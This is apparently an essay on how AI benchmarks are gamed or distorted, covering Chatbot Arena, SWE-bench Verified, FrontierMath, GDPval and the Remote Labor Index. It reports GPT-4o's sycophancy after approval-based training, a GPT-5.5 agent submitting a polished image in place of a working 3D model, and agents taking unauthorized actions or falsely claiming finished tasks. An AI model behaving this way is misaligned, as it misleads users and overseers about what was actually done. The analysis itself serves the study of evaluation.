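Arena also gives developers the questions that visitors ask, which they can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They put the combined share of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic at 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

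Several practices contributed to this imbalance. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in as many as 34% of battles, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3%. Private testing also brought in more questions, as when Cohere's share of them rose from 5.9% to 19.4% because it ran three versions instead of one. A developer that ran its model on its own computers saw every question sent to that model, but one whose model ran elsewhere could request only 20% of the data.

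LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that open models accounted for 40.9% of its battles, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because they count different models. Singh and colleagues' figure, which is 8.9% in their paper, covers only fully open-source models. Another 29.7% in their count went to models whose weights are public but whose training code or data may not be. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

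To measure how much Arena data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then used a language model to judge each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
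|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's share of wins more than doubled, which would equal a gain of about 205 points on Arena's scale. Its scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly. With a fixed training budget, training more on one kind of question improved the model's performance on that kind but not on another.

LMArena objected that no human had voted in this experiment, so it does not show a gain of that size on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in the usual ways, and it could be weaker for a model tuned on Arena data. MMLU is also a weak check for side effects, because a model learns most of the facts it needs for that test before this stage of training. A test of coding or long documents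 would have shown more about what the Arena examples displaced.

Training on one month's Arena questions helps a model answer the next month's, partly because many questions recur. Of about 197,000 conversations that Cohere received through Arena, roughly a fifth duplicated or nearly duplicated another from the same month, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Arena's users also have unusual interests. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A model tuned on this sample would be better prepared for Arena than for a bank's customers.

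Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and a slightly higher share of open ones, between 87% and 90%. Retiring models can distort the ratings of those that remain, because the mix of questions changes. In one simulation, model B beat model D in 90% of battles on one type of question but only 20% on another. When D was retired before the second type became common, its early defeats continued to raise B's rating, and the order of the models changed.

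### How Arena changed its rules

LMArena rejected the charge that it had an unstated policy of favouring large developers. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the leaderboard, had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and said that it would list only models available to the public. LMArena also wrote that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena had capacity for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That is a good reason to doubt deliberate favouritism. Yet LMArena promised to say explicitly in future that developers could test several versions, which suggests that its earlier rules had not made this option clear to developers who might have used it.

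The permission is explicit in LMArena's mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Singh and colleagues had asked for five changes, which Arena has adopted only in part, according to its 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's rules |
|---|---|
| Publish all scores, including those of private versions | Developers receive these scores privately and can withdraw a model |
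| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, if Arena has capacity |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list since June 2025 |

Two other changes address the Llama 4 episode more directly. A developer that wants a model scored before its full release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. Since September 2025, Arena has also put a "preliminary" label on the score of any model it first tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrive (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). A developer can still test 27 versions and announce the best score, but the label warns readers.

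In 2026 Arena also began to rank models on qualities that voters tend to miss. Its Alignment Index, introduced in October, uses real sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as taking unauthorized actions or falsely claiming to have finished a task. If customers follow the index, reliability will become a more visible capability, and developers will have more reason to improve it.

Arena's early scores for AI agents show how difficult agents' performance is to measure. One score counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026, and two weeks later it fixed a similar fault in a score for recovering from failed computer commands. A developer that had trained its agents to improve on either score might have made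 them worse.

### Flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Unlike Arena, which depends on opinions, a programming benchmark can run the code to see whether it works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that users reported in 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was at the time, and must write a fix. It succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests, which check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

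Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them. Three engineers examined each task, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers were soon reporting scores on it regularly when they announced new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to limits in the models or flaws in the tasks.

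OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned.
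- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages apply only to tasks that o3 found difficult, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably much lower. The flaws affect about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If those tasks were impossible to pass and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the record at the time.

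Scores have still gone well beyond that. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul cites a score of 93.9%, which would require a model to pass at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks. A very capable model might guess some of the hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code, or it might remember the original fix.

OpenAI found evidence that its own GPT-5.2 had drawn on memory after the model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a setting that its description did not specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning recalled which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three leading models for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced details of the original fixes, including a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of a task's description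 and the corrected line of code when given little more than the task's number.

Models can memorise benchmark tasks without any cheating by developers, who train them on public code to make them better programmers. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can calculate how much of any score came from memory. Unfair tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so the two errors may partly cancel out.

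On 23 February 2026 OpenAI said that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI had little to lose, because a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the record. But OpenAI published evidence against its own model too, and Epoch AI, which tests models independently, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI uses measures of progress in software engineering in its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities, so a misleading score could confuse its safety staff as well as its customers.

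OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Paul reports that the top score falls from 93.9% on Verified to 77.8% on Pro. Some of this 16-point gap may come from harder tasks rather than inflated scores on Verified.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Developers can also influence a benchmark by paying for it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had answered about 25% of the questions on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored around 2%. Epoch AI had commissioned the problems from mathematicians, and OpenAI had paid for them. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until o3's release. The organisations also had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems.

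Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for a trustworthy test. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI's earlier, higher score came from a different version with more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. The lower score therefore does not show that o3 had seen any answers.

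OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath is easy to defend, because good benchmarks are expensive and Esposito and Zhang expect private producers to build too few. Keeping the funding secret is harder to justify, because readers who knew about it could have asked who had access to the solutions before deciding how much the record meant. With 3DMark, outsiders knew that hardware makers funded the benchmark and could take that into account when Futuremark withdrew its accusation against Nvidia.

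### Reported and unreported benchmarks

If developers routinely tune their models for the benchmarks they advertise, or publish only their best results, models should do better on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found only a small difference.

They first needed a way to compare scores from different benchmarks. Their statistical model gives each AI model *m* a capability C*ₘ* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D*ᵦ*, and predicts that

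score = σ(α*ᵦ*(C*ₘ* − D*ᵦ*))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α*ᵦ* determines how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit more capable should score 73% if α*ᵦ* is 1. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

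To test for gaming, the researchers treated a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. Benchmarks without published scores tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers considered only benchmarks created since 2024, and selected nine with published scores and ten without. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. To put both estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups, and repeated the calculation with different shared benchmarks.

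On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress. Ho and colleagues then divided the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each reference benchmark, to see how large a difference would arise by chance. The random groups differed by at least as much in 10% to 37% of cases, depending on the reference, with an average of 22%, so by the usual standards the original difference could easily be due to chance.

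This is useful evidence against the view that published scores come mostly from tuning. If developers had inflated each advertised result by a year's worth of progress, and some had inflated theirs much more than others, the difference would probably have been larger. But a test with 19 benchmarks can easily miss a moderate effect, and the estimate is in the direction critics would expect.

The method would also miss some kinds of gaming. Suppose every developer tunes its models for one benchmark to the same degree, and all their scores rise. Because the equation allows the benchmark's difficulty to vary, the fit would underestimate that difficulty and leave the estimates of the models' capabilities unchanged. The method can detect only tuning that benefits some models more than others, yet commercial pressure could well affect all the leading developers similarly.

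The study also defines a reported benchmark very broadly. If Meta has published a score on a test, the test counts as reported for Anthropic's models too, which dilutes any effect of tuning by a single company. Ho and colleagues avoided collecting data on models that developers had heavily tuned for one benchmark. That was sensible for measuring general progress, but it removed some of the clearest potential examples of gaming. Google DeepMind, whose scores the study examined, funded the work and employs two of the researchers.

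Most importantly, the study compares benchmarks with other benchmarks. If developers have neglected month-long work in favour of tasks that fit into a short test, scores will rise on both groups of benchmarks, and the difference between them will not reveal the neglect.

The same paper offers some evidence that developers build models with different strengths. Anthropic's models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, in which a model must work out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Since many of Anthropic's business customers buy its models for programming, its engineers may have been trying to increase sales as much as raise scores. But these differences were modest. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, a single number for each model explained about 81% of the variation in scores.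 Abilities that can be tested seem to improve largely together, as they would if work on one also helped with the others.

### Reliable rankings from unreliable scores

Inflated scores might also matter less than they seem to. Computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that benchmarks have ranked models well even when the scores meant little outside the test.

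Hardt's best evidence comes from image recognition. For almost a decade, researchers competed on ImageNet, whose test questions anyone could download, and on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Models that did better on CIFAR-10 generally did better on ImageNet, and those that did better on ImageNet did better on many other sets of pictures, although statistical theory suggests that so much reuse should have ruined both benchmarks. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of messy web pictures as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar sets.

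Paul finds much the same with language models. When researchers reworded 264,761 questions, the rankings had a Kendall correlation above 0.9, so at least 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. The models also kept their order between SWE-bench Verified and Pro, though they scored lower on Pro. The largest fall was on a series of abstract puzzles, where the top score dropped from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on its successor. When scores are that low, readers can learn very little about what the best model can do, even from a correct ranking.

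Hardt thinks rankings are less dependable for language models than they were for image recognition. Developers of image models trained them on the same pictures, but today's developers choose their own training data and rarely disclose it. A weaker model may rank first because it was trained on more questions like those in the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every model the same training on similar questions before the test. Benchmarks meant to test similar skills often rank models differently, but their rankings agree much more after this step. However, the method measures a model's potential, and customers who use the model as sold may care more about its present performance. It also requires access to train each model, which developers of proprietary models may not give.

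When a leaderboard averages ranks across tasks, adding weak models can change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. With only these two models, A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither model has changed. Rankings also vary substantially between subjects within MMLU, as Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*. A law firm may therefore learn little from an overall ranking if the top model leads because of its physics scores.

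A reliable ranking may be enough for buyers who only need to choose between existing models, but it does not show whether the best one is good enough for the job. Sanmi Koyejo, who took part in the audit of Arena, argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready to use.

A benchmark can also rank developers reliably while leading them to build different capabilities than they otherwise would have, which is the distortion described in the third link. In the earlier example, the benchmark weighted reasoning at 0.7 and reliability at 0.3, while users wanted the reverse. Suppose three developers have 12, 10 and 8 units of effort, and all spend 80% on reasoning and the rest on reliability. Their benchmark scores are 7.4, 6.2 and 5.0, and their users' satisfaction scores are 4.6, 3.8 and 3.0. The benchmark puts them in the right order,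 although all three could have served their users better.

If the smallest developer now spends 60% of its effort on reliability, its users' satisfaction rises to 4.3, above that of the developer with 10 units, while its benchmark score falls to 3.7. It still ranks last on the benchmark even though its product is now the second best. Rankings are therefore most trustworthy when all developers respond to the benchmark in the same way, and they are unfair to a developer that works on something else.

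## Benchmark scores, paid work and the choice of training tasks

An audit can establish whether a score was obtained honestly, but customers want to know whether the model can do a job. Since 2025 several groups have tested models on tasks drawn from paid work. Their results are relevant to the third link, because a developer's reasons for choosing public tests would matter much less if the skills built for those tests carried over fully to ordinary jobs.

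### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI named its benchmark GDPval after gross domestic product. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy and 44 mainly digital occupations within them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take a person about seven hours each. Another professional in the same occupation scores a model by comparing its work with a human's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour.

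In 2025 the best model on GDPval, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 the following March. Each GDPval task comes with full instructions and every file the model needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context, models did worse. Presentation also affected scores. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its layouts and calculations raised its win rate by five percentage points without any change to the model.

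The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects, such as a 3D model of an engagement ring or an animated advertisement for a tree surgeon. Its creators obtained 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total and $600 on average, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with those that a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

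*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, on which the best agent at the time automated 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Out of 240 projects, these rates equal 15, 20 and 38 successes, up from six. The five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, but the rise from six to 38 is too large for that.

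Some of that rise came from a better setup. The evaluators gave the newer models stronger software tools and added a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project because it costs more to run, while the other two had $50. A client would also want the best available setup, so the results are a fair measure of what AI can do for a business, but a less reliable measure of how much the models themselves improved.

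The best models of autumn 2025 scored 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both figures are accurate, but GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, slides and spreadsheets, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require a model to operate design or video software. A company announcing a model could describe it as nearly equal to professionals or as almost useless to them, depending on which benchmark it quoted.

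Other tests from mid-2026 add to the evidence that long, loosely defined work was still difficult for AI. Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that every agent, including Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tier. AA-Briefcase gives a model thousands of emails, messages and meeting transcripts from projects that last several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of its tasks. This is a strict standard, though, and a draft that misses one requirement may still save someone a day of work.

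The most recent comparison, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tried six newer models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI do themselves. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of benchmark scores. This shows that a model can top the benchmarks and still fall short in a job its testers know very well. Epoch is one small employer whose work is mostly research and writing, so the result may not hold for a call centre.

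In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

OpenAI did not give a score on GDPval, its own measure of paid work, when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) pointed out. It may have dropped GDPval because scores had risen too high to separate new models. Although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports results in office work and computer use, it opens with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a hacking test. The model scored 99.9% on the puzzles in a setup that let it carry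 its earlier reasoning forward, but 62.7% in the puzzle organisation's standard setup.

### Measuring productivity directly

Another approach is to time people working with and without AI tools. The evaluator METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract). METR randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI on. With AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tasks took 19% longer. The programmers had expected to work about 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed AI had sped them up by about 20%.

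These models already scored well on coding benchmarks, so the trial became a standard example of scores that don't carry over to real work. However, the case was unusual because the programmers knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the slowdown of 2% to 39%, and the models are now long out of date.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the original group and 4% for the newcomers. The intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the original group and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the newcomers, so neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

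METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Many programmers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%, but if the programmer withholds those three tasks, the trial will show no saving.

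Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* (VibecodedThis) cites a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable. METR's first trial is a good reason to discount such answers. The same article reports that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees gamed it. If employees run a model just to raise their ranking, their employer pays more but gets no more work done. Growing sales to businesses are therefore slightly weaker evidence of customer satisfaction than they seem, although few companies will keep paying for something that doesn't help them.

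### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

Agent benchmarks concentrate heavily on programming, though most workers and most of the economic value of work are in other fields. Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* by matching 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to American occupations.

Developers may have good reason not to spread their effort across fields in proportion to employment. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields that can earn a high return on expensive models, such as chip design, finance and software. Their benchmark leaves out government, property and insurance for this reason. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched in early November 2026. If they are right, a developer that concentrates on programming is serving the customers who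 will pay most, and the mismatch between its focus and the labour market is not a sign of distortion.

### How a target chosen for publicity enters training

A benchmark can influence a model even if the developer never trains on its questions. Suppose a team wants a good score on a benchmark of spreadsheet problems for an upcoming release. It studies the published examples and builds or buys several thousand similar problems, each with a program that checks the final figures. Engineers call a set of tasks with a way of marking them an *environment*. After the team adds this environment to the model's training, the score goes up, although a search of the training data for leaked benchmark questions would find none.

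In one common version of the training, the model attempts the same problem 16 times and a program marks each attempt 1 or 0. If four attempts pass, the average mark is 0.25. The passes are 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below, so the training software adjusts the model to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the unsuccessful ones less likely. If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The most useful training problems are therefore ones that the model solves some of the time. Esposito and Zhang found that benchmark questions are also most informative when they are near the limit of what models can do, so a good new benchmark is a useful guide to what to train on next.

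This works best for tasks that are quick to mark. A thousand problems with 16 attempts each require 16,000 marks. A program can run that many software tests in an afternoon. At GDPval's rate of over an hour per comparison, experts would need more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person.

Developers can use another model as the judge, but it may accept work that people would reject. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the judge's estimate was 18.8% and the human figure was 8.3%. On one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a beautiful picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.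 A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and if a developer used one that looked only at the picture, training would reward the model for submitting fake images of its work.

The best-known account of how tests shape training comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024 and now runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, "from what I hear", every company has teams that produce new training environments (Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Sutskever said they want the model to look good on release, so they take inspiration from the tests, probably without meaning to. He offered this as a possible explanation for why models do so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

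Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. The comparison depends on a separate claim that models generalise much worse than people. If practice on contest problems taught a model to program well in general, modelling training tasks on the tests would do no harm.

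Sutskever knows the field well, but his account of other companies is hearsay, and his own company is betting on a different approach. Other insiders have given partly similar accounts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that teams at AI laboratories inevitably build environments close to the benchmarks. Yann LeCun described a cruder practice when he said that Meta had "fudged" its Llama 4 results. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic says that it has thousands of environments, which confirms the scale of the practice but not why any particular task is chosen.

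In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers use a variety of methods, but mostly to harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. This first stage is called *pretraining*, and developers do not aim it at any one benchmark. If most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, training on tasks chosen for a launch can change only part of that ability.

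Figures from OpenAI, Pachocki's company, show how large that part can be. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so Sutskever's explanation fits the models of 2025 better than it fits the latest ones.

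### Easy to train and profitable to sell

Programming and mathematics may lead for reasons unrelated to publicity. A program can mark the answers, which makes training cheap, and companies pay a great deal for software. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a stronger focus on reinforcement learning. A developer interested only in profit would also have moved toward whatever was suddenly improving fastest.

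Mathematics is a better test than programming of why companies choose particular training tasks. Programming is easy to mark, profitable and impressive, so any of these could explain the choice. Proofs are also easy to mark and attract press coverage, but few customers pay for them. Profit could still explain the choice of mathematics if training on it improves reasoning in other subjects, or if it costs so little that a company needs hardly any return. Both are plausible.

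Bookkeeping is the opposite case. A program can check whether accounts balance, and businesses would pay for reliable help, but the work is unlikely to attract press coverage. Developers don't seem to neglect such work, as they would if publicity decided what they train models to do. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-6 Astra filling in an American tax form, formatting a legal document and competing in Excel, and it says the model can update customer records.

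Profit and ease of marking do not fully explain the choice of training tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra led their benchmark overall but was poor at software engineering, perhaps the most lucrative field they test. The need for capital may also influence when companies train and release models. *AI in 2025* infers that developers could not afford to expand pretraining and reinforcement learning at the same time, and had to keep releasing models to attract investment. These pressures would favour whichever method gave results soonest. However, this is an outsider's inference, and impatient customers would push a company to do the same.

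Ease and profit are probably enough to explain why companies train models on programming. Publicity is a more plausible motive for training on mathematics and abstract puzzles, where sales are harder to find. It also clearly influences which results a company puts at the top of its announcement, but that advertising decision may have no effect on training.

### Why a model guesses

How a benchmark awards points can matter as much as what it tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, examines why chatbots confidently state false things. It argues that pretraining makes some errors statistically unavoidable, and that the usual scoring methods then discourage developers from removing them.

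Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. The model should always guess. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The guess is worth

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2.2

and the model does better to admit ignorance. In general, with a penalty of *k* points, a guess pays only if the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). For a penalty of 3, that threshold is 75%.

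OpenAI gave an example from its own models when it announced the paper. On a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini was right slightly more often than GPT-5-thinking-mini but wrong almost three times as often. The last two columns give points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |
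| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put o4-mini ahead, although most people would rather use the other model. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They recommend changing how these benchmarks are scored, because adding a separate hallucination test would have little effect if the others still rewarded guessing. They also recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can use it to decide when to answer.

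This is the clearest case in which pursuing a visible score harms a hidden quality, calibration. It requires neither dishonesty nor a special interest in publicity, since a university researcher who trained a model on the same marking scheme would get the same behaviour. GPT-5-thinking-mini's 52% is also evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up two points of accuracy for far fewer errors. The right penalty for errors depends on the use, from a high one for a doctor checking a dose to none for a novelist looking for character names.

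### Training on approval

Users' reactions can also serve as scores. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In two accounts of the episode, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery under control. People often like agreement at the time, even if the advice later turns out badly. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later said that it should have paid more attention to the testers,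 and that it would treat such problems as a reason to delay a release.

OpenAI moved ChatGPT toward what users approved of at first sight, which made the product worse, much as one would expect from feature fatigue. The episode is weaker evidence about demonstrations to investors or the press, because the company was trying to please people who already used ChatGPT. OpenAI also corrected the problem quickly, because millions of people could see the flattery and share examples. Milder flattery might have lasted much longer.

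### A quarrel over perplexity

In late 2026 the leading developers began to discuss limits on how quickly AI should advance, which requires a measure of how capable a model is. On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model assigns a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. Then

loss = average of −ln *p*
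perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its loss is 0.92 and its perplexity is 2.5, and lower is better for both. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely options.

Perplexity makes a poor demonstration, because no customer would be impressed by a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.88. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI has nevertheless tracked it since at least 2019, and from GPT-3.5 onward measured it on internal code kept out of training. A company that directs its research by this measure is not simply following public leaderboards, which counts against a strong version of the second link. Outsiders cannot check the results, though, because the code is private. Pachocki, OpenAI's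 chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they are better able to understand and monitor AI.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it because it does not account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

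| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 had the higher capability score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

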